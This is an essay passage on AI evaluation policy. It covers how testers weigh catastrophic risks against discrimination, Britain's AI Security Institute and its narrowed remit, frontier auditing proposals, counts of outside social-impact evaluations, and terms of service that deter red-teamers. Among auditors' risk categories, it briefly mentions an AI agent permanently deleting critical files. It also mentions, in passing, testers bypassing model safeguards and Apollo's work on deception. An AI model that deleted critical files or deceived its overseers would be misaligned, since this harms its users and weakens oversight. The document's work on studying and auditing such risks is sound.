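The institute puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and the harm at 1,000,000 units, which makes the expected harm 1,000 units. It considers the discrimination certain and puts the harm at 500 units. Each week of testing for either problem has a 20 percent chance of finding it and getting it fixed, if earlier weeks have not. With *s* weeks on the attack and the rest on discrimination, the expected harm prevented is:

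1,000 × (1 − 0.8^s) + 500 × (1 − 0.8^(10 − s))

If testing time is divided into whole weeks, the best plan is seven weeks on the attack and three on discrimination, which prevents about 1,034 units of harm. Ten weeks on the attack would prevent only about 893, because the later weeks add little. The attack should therefore not get all the testing, even with twice the expected harm. The table shows the best plan after changing one assumption at a time.

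| Assumption | Weeks on the attack | Weeks on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 7 | 3 |
| The chance of an attack is 1 in 100 | 10 | 0 |
| The chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9 |
| Discrimination counts twice as heavily | 5 | 5 |
| A week of testing for the attack has a 5 percent chance of success | 5 | 5 |
| Others would prevent four-fifths of the discrimination anyway | 10 | 0 |

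The chance of an attack matters most, but testers know least about it. They can measure whether a model gives good advice on growing a virus, but they mostly have to guess how many people would want to use that advice and how many of them would succeed. Comparing different harms also requires a value judgment, since no measurement shows how many lost job interviews are as bad as one death.

In the bottom row, the institute's priorities depend on what other bodies can do. If regulators and independent auditors would prevent 400 of the 500 units of discrimination, the institute can prevent at most 100, and its first week on discrimination would achieve less than its tenth week on the attack. Someone who cares a great deal about discrimination could still conclude that the institute should prioritize the attack.

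Real tester-weeks are less interchangeable than these. A virologist cannot simply switch to auditing job interviews, so an institute decides much of what it will test when it chooses whom to hire.

### Why others may judge discrimination better

Discrimination happens in decisions about people. A tester who compares a model's scores for men's and women's résumés doesn't know which employers will use the model, what instructions they will add, or how often a recruiter will overrule it. The employer knows these things or can find out. A regulator may be able to demand the employer's records and compare applicants with the people who got interviews.

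A court can also consider whether the employer had a good enough reason. In many countries, a requirement that screens out more women than men can be lawful if the job calls for it, as might be the case with a strength test for firefighters. Model testers can't determine this from a gap in a model's scores. If the employer broke the law, a court can also order compensation, which model testers cannot do.

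The EU drafters used a version of this argument in March 2025. The European Commission's third draft put risks to fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination, on a list for "potential consideration" rather than the main list. A note explained that some of the risks left off the main list were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". It named the Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The note did not match particular risks to particular laws or identify who would do any testing.

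Project DISCO, a blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (a technology trade group), went further and objected even to "harmful manipulation", which the drafters had kept on the main list. It argued that nobody can reasonably assess this risk in a model without tying it to manipulation specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

More than a dozen organizations and experts answered the drafters in CDT's letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They argued that risks to fundamental rights arise in the model as well as in the products built on it, partly because of how developers train and fine-tune models. They also read the AI Act as requiring developers to assess systemic risks even when someone else must also assess them. On this view, a hiring company's responsibility for its tool does not relieve the model's developer of its own duty.

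Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose AI models to car engines, saying that regulators set safety standards for an engine rather than certify each type of vehicle built with it. The comparison is imperfect because European regulators also approve whole types of vehicle, but that practice is a fair precedent for testing both the AI model and the product.

In the United States, older and broader laws can support the competence argument. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate, whether they choose applicants by hand or with software. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and people injured by a product can sue under tort law. In April 2023, officials from the Commission and three other federal agencies jointly declared that their existing legal authority covers automated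 systems as it does other practices.

That declaration was about enforcing the law. A supporter of dividing the work also has to argue that enforcement makes it unnecessary for outsiders to test frontier models for the same harms. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal records that uninvited testers can't get, but someone has to bring the case first. Tort law is also better suited to physical injuries than to harms such as losing a chance at a job interview.

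### Britain assigns bias to other programs

The British government applied both arguments in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

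Ten days later, on February 24, Kyle said in a written statement that the institute's work did not center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" and that the department dealt with these matters elsewhere (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). It did so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported the development of "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination", and through its work on AI assurance, which Kyle described as making sure that the country adopts AI safely and responsibly.

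Kyle (2025) set out the same division in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. The letter also drew on the priority argument, stating that AI systems had clearly improved over the previous 18 months at the abilities most relevant to national security. The institute would work with defense scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, and test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

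Kyle's remark about deciding what counts as bias suggests another possible reason for the division. People disagree politically about which differences in treatment are unfair, and a technical institute that takes a side may lose support when the government changes. Testing whether models can help someone make nerve gas carries less of that risk, because hardly anyone defends nerve gas.

However, Kyle's division of the work did not separate severe harms from present ones. AI is already used for fraud and to produce child sexual abuse images, and the institute got a new team to study such criminal misuse with the Home Office. Like terrorism and cyberattacks, these harms involve an offender, whereas many cases of algorithmic discrimination do not.

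The two programs also did not replace the work the institute might have done. Supporting solutions to bias can produce useful methods, and assurance can help an organization check the AI it buys. But neither the statement nor the letter named anyone who would test the next frontier model for discrimination before its release.

Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, raised the same problem. In remarks quoted at length in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle called national security an essential duty of government and fast action on criminal misuse "laudable", but was "deeply concerned" that the AI Security Institute's new scope excluded bias. Birtwistle also found it unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on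 bias in AI*, Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was more worried about transparency. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said that security and transparency strengthen each other and should not compete. He argued that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* also reports the department's reply that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

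The reply is not fully consistent with the institute's history. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in 2023, he promised that it would explore all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. According to The Independent, its remit still included AI's wider effects on society when it was renamed. Bias had therefore been part of the institute's work as announced, though it may never have been a high priority.

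Some of the unease came from people concerned with severe risks. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) took no position on bias but objected to a focus on misuse alone. The group compared this to worrying only about an airplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the plane itself. In a letter sent ten days later, Kyle partly addressed the objection by acknowledging that risks might come from the models themselves.

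In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, questioned whether the institute would do its narrower job well. Khlaaf warned that superficial checks could clear AI for military use before it was ready, and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. Limiting testers to a short list of severe risks doesn't make them independent. The press release that renamed the institute also announced a government partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

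### What has to be true of the other regimes

Dividing the work succeeds only if laws or regulators address the harms that model testers leave out. Britain, the EU and the United States have such laws and regulators for discrimination. Newer harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may not fit so easily into an established body of law.

Those laws must also apply to frontier models or to the products built on them. CDT reviewed the laws the EU drafters had named and found gaps in each. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, and only to some of those. A product built on a frontier model may not count as high-risk. If it does, the company that built it has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. CDT argued that this limit could exclude bias from the underlying model.

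The other laws also have limits. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Whether data protection law covers a particular model depends on the case. CDT was campaigning for a broader code when it described these limits, but most of them are written into the laws.

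A law can apply to a model without anyone testing whether the model complies. A ban on discrimination lets a rejected applicant complain and may let a regulator investigate, but it doesn't oblige either of them to examine a model, and whoever does so needs money, access and a reason to look. The third draft didn't fill this gap, because it required outside assessors to examine only the systemic risks that the developer had identified. If the developer left out discrimination, the assessors had no duty to test for it, even if no regulator had done so.

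In the ten-week example, the institute could ignore discrimination because other regimes would prevent four-fifths of it. If they prevented only half, the institute should spend two of the ten weeks on discrimination. If they prevented a fifth, it should spend three weeks, the same as if they did nothing.

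## The case for one wider audit that covers both kinds of harm

Outside testers could fill some of the gaps that regulators and courts leave without giving up their work on weapons and cyberattacks. Supporters of a wider audit want tests for severe risks to continue and want outsiders to examine societal harms too, but they disagree about who should do the work. One proposal relies on private auditors who examine a whole company, and another relies on a public institute that works with the regulators of particular sectors.

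### Four categories of risk

The most detailed plan for private audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to focus on risks where a company's action or inaction leads directly to harm, and they list four categories as a minimum:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud and large-scale disinformation;
- unintended system behavior, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files;
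- information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or its users' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", which arise from the interaction of people and AI, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and help with self-harm.

In each category, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole organization because a company has many models and changes them often, so a favorable finding about one version can mislead people about the rest.

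The paper compares these categories with the policies of leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and with California's SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and the EU code of practice.

| Risk category | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Unintended system behavior | Partial | Partial | Full |
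| Information security | Full | Full | Full |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partial | None | Partial |

Emergent social phenomena get the least coverage. But the comparison is based only on what the documents include, and a company can name a risk in its policy without inviting anyone to test for it.

To check the list for gaps, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms. The four categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This suggests that the list covers the harms people notice and report, but the check could miss harms such as a slight bias spread over thousands of hiring decisions, which may never produce a reported incident.

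The list meets only some of the critics' demands. It includes emotional dependence and large-scale disinformation, but discrimination is not among its examples. An auditor could still treat a biased résumé score as unintended behavior if it could plausibly cause large-scale harm.

The paper's design excludes many labor harms because it leaves out structural risks, which come from the way AI reshapes the systems and incentives around it. Its examples are economic transformation, the loss of skills as people hand analytical work to AI, and greater vulnerability to power cuts. The paper omits these risks because it requires a direct link between a harm and a company's conduct. If thousands of employers replace staff with models from several developers, an audit of one developer won't reveal who caused the unemployment. Brundage and colleagues do not oppose auditing structural risks, and they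 suggest that companies could usefully disclose information about them. They also expect the scope to change over time and think someone could accept the rest of their plan with a different list of risks.

### Testing products with sector regulators

The public version of the wider audit comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published when Britain's AISI was about six months old. The institute's researchers spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations and concluded that tests of models could not establish whether the products built on them were safe. Developers can train a model on the test questions or pick the tests that suit them. A small change to a product can override its safeguards, so the version AISI examines may behave differently from the one the public uses. Nobody knows all the ways a general-purpose model will be used, whereas a drug regulator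 knows roughly how patients will take a drug.

They proposed that AISI and sector regulators develop ways to test particular products for effectiveness as well as safety. AISI could start with tools the government was trying out, such as an assistant called Red Box, and study how they affected the staff who used them. A new law would let AISI and the regulators demand access to models, training data and documents, including information on labor practices in the supply chain. It would also let them block a release or remove an unsafe product from the market. The researchers noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, well above AISI's budget, and suggested that a levy on industry might be necessary.

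Part of the case is out of date. In May 2024, the researchers cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI early access to their latest models. AISI has since tested important models before release, including GPT-6.2 Astra, though still by agreement with the developer. The proposed powers have made less progress. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute was still setting out tests for an AI bill in August 2025, and the government had not yet begun consulting on it.

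In the United States, NIST has tried something similar on a small scale. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. NIST combined model tests, deliberate attempts to make the applications fail, and field trials. The scenarios, which included a meal planner, were far from hiring or welfare decisions, so the pilot is better evidence that the procedure can work than that it finds serious harms.

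### How smaller harms could lead to a catastrophe

A theoretical argument for combining the two kinds of testing, rather than running them separately, is that present harms can contribute to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive route, the cause is one abrupt event, as in the well-known thought experiment where a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the resources that people need to live. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock that it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

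Kasirzadeh says the second route is like climate change, in which each emission seems minor. A disruption begins in one part of society, such as the economy, and spreads through its links to politics and the military. Feedback then amplifies the disruption. As disruptions build up, society becomes less able to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined crisis in 2040. By then fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

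One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring and simulation. It is still unclear which signals would give early warning.

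The scenario shows how a collapse could happen but doesn't establish how likely it is. It also partly supports people who would put severe risks first, because a cyberattack sets off the collapse, and model testers already try to prevent cyberattacks. Kasirzadeh could answer that a society in that condition would soon face another shock.

The argument supports connected institutions more than it supports a single audit. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. An auditor inside one company would see little of a process that involves many companies. Mass unemployment, an important part of the scenario, is also a structural risk of the kind that Brundage and colleagues leave out. Kasirzadeh acknowledges, too, that not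 every social harm has existential implications. People who want hiring tools tested because discrimination is wrong don't need this argument, and it may not help them.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that only a sociotechnical approach, like the one civil-society groups later urged on NIST, could limit both the current and potential dangers of AI. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. They judged the dominant technical agenda inadequate and noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

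Whether a model's knowledge of viruses leads to an attack depends partly on who can use the model and what laboratory suppliers will sell them, just as the effect of a biased résumé score depends on what the recruiter does with it. AISI's 2026 cyber tests only partly support the case for a wider audit, because technical testing was enough to discover the danger. Reducing that danger, however, depended on whether organizations improved their defenses.

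In November 2023, AI safety researchers met with specialists in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics at a Stanford meeting that Lazar helped organize, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The later *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* found significant overlap in what the two groups want from AI. This overlap makes joint research easier, but auditors would still have to decide how to divide a limited number of tester-weeks between the two kinds of harm.

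### Would a wider audit be too thin or too slow?

A wider audit dilutes scarce expertise if the number of testers is fixed. Some dilution can still be worthwhile, as in the ten-week example, and an institute with money to hire more specialists could avoid it.

Delay is harder to avoid. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks to a few months. One at the second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, takes months at least, far longer than invited testers usually get before a launch. If every release had to wait for such an audit, developers would have a strong reason to resist a wide scope.

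But much of an audit doesn't have to happen before a release. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, further reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Apollo Research for assessments that run alongside training and so never block a release. Under such a schedule, auditors could test a model's hacking ability before launch and study emotional dependence once people have used it long enough to become dependent.

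The objection applies more strongly to the Ada Lovelace proposal, because a regulator that can block a product for discriminating has to decide before the product goes on sale. The researchers accept this and compare AI with medicines, which companies cannot sell without approval. So the two versions of the wider audit differ on whether evidence of a societal harm should be able to stop a release.

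Competence is a separate problem, because few organizations understand virology, computer security, employment discrimination and adolescent psychology equally well. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire subcontractors or form a consortium. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers nine criteria for choosing who should design a particular test, applied in two steps to find bodies that are both capable and suitable. For instance, a company may have the skills to design a test of its own model but also have a conflict of interest. The Ada Lovelace researchers would rely on sector regulators for much of the missing knowledge.

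Dividing the audit among specialists answers most of the objection, but the lead auditor still has to choose them and judge how much each finding matters. If a security firm leads the audit, it might give the psychologists a few days and a short appendix. Readers could then take a broad audit as reassurance about harms that nobody examined closely. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Their assurance levels are meant to prevent this misunderstanding, but for that to work, auditors must report a separate level for each kind of harm.

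### What changed in 2026

The organization closest to the wider position is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, launched in January 2026. It is mainly a think tank that runs trial audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make such audits possible rather than become a regular auditor.

In August, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the engineering consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists weapons of mass destruction as a hazard alongside suicide and self-harm. Secure hardware hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. According to MINT Lab, this added less than 5 percent to the computing needed, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review.

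The trial showed that one outside test can include both kinds of harm. But it involved a small, cheap model, and AVERI gave the results to Google in confidence. Because AILuminate grades a model's responses to prompts, it can reveal that a model encourages self-harm, but not that users are becoming dependent on the model.

Legislators did not adopt the full scope. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that on July 6 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will be annual and start in 2028, so they need not delay any particular release. AVERI had endorsed the bill, but the law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. It requires auditors to check whether developers comply with it, but not to examine discrimination or emotional dependence.

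On September 10, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, a California law on children's use of companion chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzes the bill as it stood on June 25. That version required annual independent audits and a risk assessment that drew on data from actual use, and it covered harms including severe psychological harm and unlawful discrimination. Legislators amended the bill again before the Assembly passed it on August 31, so the audit requirement in the final law may differ.

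OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Earlier in the year, it had joined the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that also required independent audits. They dropped it after child-safety advocates and other groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. So at least one leading developer was willing to accept outside audits for some societal harms in products that children use. But neither state put those harms and catastrophic risks into the same audit.

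## What outsiders actually test

The complaint that outsiders leave societal and present-day harms untested is partly true. Academics and other uninvited testers have published hundreds of results on bias in large models, but mostly after the models were released. Invited testers, who may get access earlier, mostly examine other dangers. Almost nobody publishes evaluations of how developers treat the people who label their training data.

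### A count of social-impact evaluations

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the first large count of such tests. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the final version in 2026. The paper covers what developers reported when they released 186 models between 2018 and 2025, along with 248 sources that appeared after release. Of those 248 sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers tested competitors' models as well as their own.

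Volunteers scored the reports on seven dimensions, according to how much detail they gave:

- 0 for no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for bias;
- 2 for a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with little about the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

For environmental and financial costs, a report could also earn 1 point for technical details that might let a reader estimate the cost, such as the type of chip and the running time. Two volunteers independently scored 390 of the items and agreed exactly on 85 percent of them.

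| Dimension | Release reports scoring above 0 (of 186) | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and harmful portrayals of groups | 61 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 77 | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and content moderators | 15 | 0 |

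Each result from outsiders is one model's evaluation on one dimension, so a paper that tests ten models can count ten times.

Developers' reporting averaged 0.77 for detail, and outsiders' averaged 2.64. The reports that companies published at release averaged only 0.56. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers built the dataset. A developer got 0 for every dimension that its release report left out, whereas an outsider's work counted only if it evaluated the dimension. Outsiders' papers also had to be peer-reviewed, and reviewers usually require a description of the method. The numbers in the table are harder to attribute to these factors. Two-thirds of the release reports contained no evaluation of bias, while outsiders produced 465 results on it.

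A larger collection of test scores suggests that outsiders are often less thorough than the 2.64 figure indicates. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the study, gathers these scores from many kinds of benchmarks, including tests of ability. Third parties supplied 92 percent of the 134,652 scores, but 78 percent of the results lack at least one detail needed to rerun the test, most often the maximum length of the model's answers.

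Outsiders have tested the models of leading companies for discrimination. Reuel and colleagues found 29 outside results on bias and 36 on unequal performance for Anthropic's models, and 27 and 42 for Google's. They found far more on sensitive content, with 101 results for Anthropic and 127 for Google. Outsiders tested American models the most, followed by Chinese ones, probably because they are the most widely used. They tested less popular models much less.

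Developers have reported less about bias and environmental impact over time. Meta described its bias tests well for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely in the latest release that the study covers. Google and Anthropic also reported less in later releases. Across all developers, the average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later.

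The trend for bias is less steady. The average fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. The study ends there, so it doesn't show whether the rise continued. Each average covers between 4 and 22 models from a changing mix of developers, so the comparisons within a single company are better evidence of a decline.

Only 8 percent of release reports scored above 0 for reporting on the working conditions of labelers and moderators, and the researchers found no outside results on the subject. A model's answers won't reveal how many people labeled its training data, where they live or what they earned. Journalists have uncovered some of this, including for the Kenyan workers who labeled text for ChatGPT. But the researchers looked for outside evidence mainly in peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, so they would have missed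 most news investigations.

The seven dimensions also cover only part of the wider dispute. They cover discrimination well, but the labor dimension is limited to the people who help build a model and leaves out workers who lose their jobs to AI or work at a pace set by an algorithm. No dimension specifically covers manipulation of users or false information. Reuel and colleagues chose to exclude effects on society such as inequality and loss of trust, because these depend on how people use a model. They also scored only what a report disclosed, so a detailed account of a poor test could still earn 3 points.

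### The invited testers missing from the count

Reuel and colleagues looked at available reports by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research but left them out of the dataset because these evaluations cover subjects, such as biosecurity, that fall outside the seven dimensions.

This decision greatly affects what the study can show. The high average for third parties comes mostly from people who tested models after release, and some of the best-known invited testers are not among them. A company could be right to cite the study as evidence that outsiders already test for bias, and a critic could also be right that the outsiders with early access do not.

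The exclusion is also modest evidence about what invited testing covers, because researchers looking for evaluations of social impact examined these reports and judged that they were about something else. However, they excluded whole reports, so they would not have counted a short passage on bias in one of them. They also did not sort the remaining sources by whether the developer had invited the testing. Most were probably uninvited, since a paper or leaderboard about a released model rarely needs the developer's agreement.

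The testing organizations' specialties fit the same pattern. Besides Apollo's work on deception and SecureBio's on biology, Brundage and colleagues mention Transluce, which concentrates on "white-box" tests that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. All the specialist organizations they identified were in the United States or Britain.

AVERI's invited trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was an exception to this pattern. It covered suicide and self-harm, but it took place long after the model's release.

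### Who runs and pays for the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization responsible for it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal, which leaves at most about 166 for outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same outside organizations appear in several developers' cards.

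These figures show that readers of system cards depend mostly on developers' own tests, for severe risks as well as for bias. The critics' demand for independent testing therefore applies to more than the harms they most want tested. The figures don't show which harms the outsiders examined, and they give every evaluation equal weight, although one may be a five-month attack on a simulated network and another an afternoon's run of a standard benchmark.

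Outside testers get their money largely from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. The paper finds this concentration significantly greater than chance would produce. Some developers fund organizations that help evaluate their models. The paper maps these ties from what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss others.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, provides an example of disclosure by listing clients on its *Support Us* page. The page lists OpenAI for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. It also lists Google DeepMind for model evaluations in 2025 and the EU AI Office for technical consultations in 2026. The page may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. FrontierMath measures ability rather than harm, but the potential conflict of interest is the same as for a safety test. Because Epoch has published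 the list, readers can take that conflict into account when they interpret a FrontierMath score.

Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports seldom include information about how testers were chosen or paid. None of the seven reports they scored from the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research did. The most recent of these reports dates from early 2025, and testers have since begun to set their own standards. They founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when a tester with a conflict of interest should step aside. Such rules could make invited testing more trustworthy without extending it to topics such as bias or labor.

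### Missing and limited tests

Testers need a way to measure a harm, and no measure existed for some harms. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found three kinds of gap. Few evaluations covered anything other than text, although models were already producing images and audio. Several ethical and social risks had no evaluations at all. Most evaluations examined the model without considering the people and institutions around it.

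All 16 authors worked at Google DeepMind, so staff at a leading developer, as well as its critics, recognized these gaps. The review describes tests available by 2024, before many of today's models existed. It covers evaluations in general, whereas Reuel and colleagues separated developers' tests from outsiders'.

A newer review, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), focuses more on the quality of the tests. It examined 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method, and found that 170 tested only for known problems, using questions fixed in advance. A typical benchmark for bias, for example, inserts the names of different groups into the same sentences and compares the model's responses. Another 33 tested for new forms of known problems, and only two tested for problems that nobody had anticipated.

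Most of the benchmarks also did not measure how serious a failure was. For 166 of them, the main or only result was the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a mildly stereotyped joke could count the same as advice to reject a qualified applicant. Yu and colleagues warn that cutting a model's toxicity score in half does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

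These limits also apply to tests for severe risks, but they matter particularly for the claim that outsiders test adequately for bias. The 465 results show that bias gets plenty of attention, but not that testers would notice a new form of it or that anyone knows how much harm the measured bias causes.

### What uninvited testers cannot reach

Uninvited testers can't examine a model before its release, so their findings come too late to inform the decision to release it. Developers sometimes publish late as well. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI published results on the fairness of GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it. By then a model may already be part of many products.

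Outside researchers also lack access to records of how people use AI models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chatbots with social media, where researchers can at least see many of the posts. Each chatbot answer goes to a single user, and companies publish little about who uses their models and for what.

Without such records, a tester can measure how often a model fails a test but not how often the failure affects anyone. Suppose two chatbots each give a biased answer to 2 percent of questions about job applicants. If one receives 1,000 such questions a day and the other 100,000, the first gives about 20 biased answers a day and the second about 2,000. An uninvited tester would give both the same score. Yu and colleagues made a similar calculation using estimates of how common different requests are in real use, and found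 that systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in the risk they pose.

Training data is usually secret too, which makes it hard to trace a bias to its source or check whether the model has already seen the test questions. To estimate environmental impact, an outsider needs to know how much computing the developer used and where, because data centers use different sources of electricity. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some providers of computing won't even disclose a data center's zip code. This helps explain why the researchers found 18 outside results on environmental impact for Google's models but none for Anthropic's.

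A model that testers can use may still be hard to study. The company can change it without notice, and if a chatbot refuses to answer, the tester may not know whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the question. Models with downloadable weights avoid many of these problems, because researchers can run a fixed copy on their own computers and look inside it. According to Longpre and colleagues, this was one reason so much independent testing in early 2024 used Meta's Llama 2. But researchers also want to test the products that millions of people use, and the weights for most of those are secret. Downloadable weights also don't come with the model's training data or a record of its use.

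### Terms of service and legal protection for testers

The rules of an ordinary customer account can discourage testing even where the access is good enough. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere) and found that their terms commonly prohibited attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce hateful or misleading material. These rules are meant to stop abuse, but a tester checking the safeguards has to do much the same things as an abuser.

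Four of the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney) had suspended accounts during public-interest research, to the authors' knowledge. In the clearest published case, the image-generation company Midjourney gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its product copied existing work. Suspensions could cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and the company could make it difficult to open a new account by blocking the same credit card and email address. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if someone's copyright violations cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

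Some researchers also feared lawsuits. American anti-hacking and copyright laws let companies sue people who get around technical controls. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research on the model amounted to hacking. Researchers may choose milder tests to avoid trouble, for example by studying text rather than more provocative images. People with contacts inside a company also seem to find it easier to join its program for outside researchers.

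It is hard to estimate how much testing these rules prevent. The terms restrict sensitive content most directly, yet it accounts for about half of the outside results that Reuel and colleagues counted. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI, for one, was often lax about enforcement. Their account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions with colleagues who had chosen to do this work, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred entirely. The restrictions probably matter less for comparing men's and women's résumés, which requires only ordinary answers, than for trying to make a model spread disinformation.

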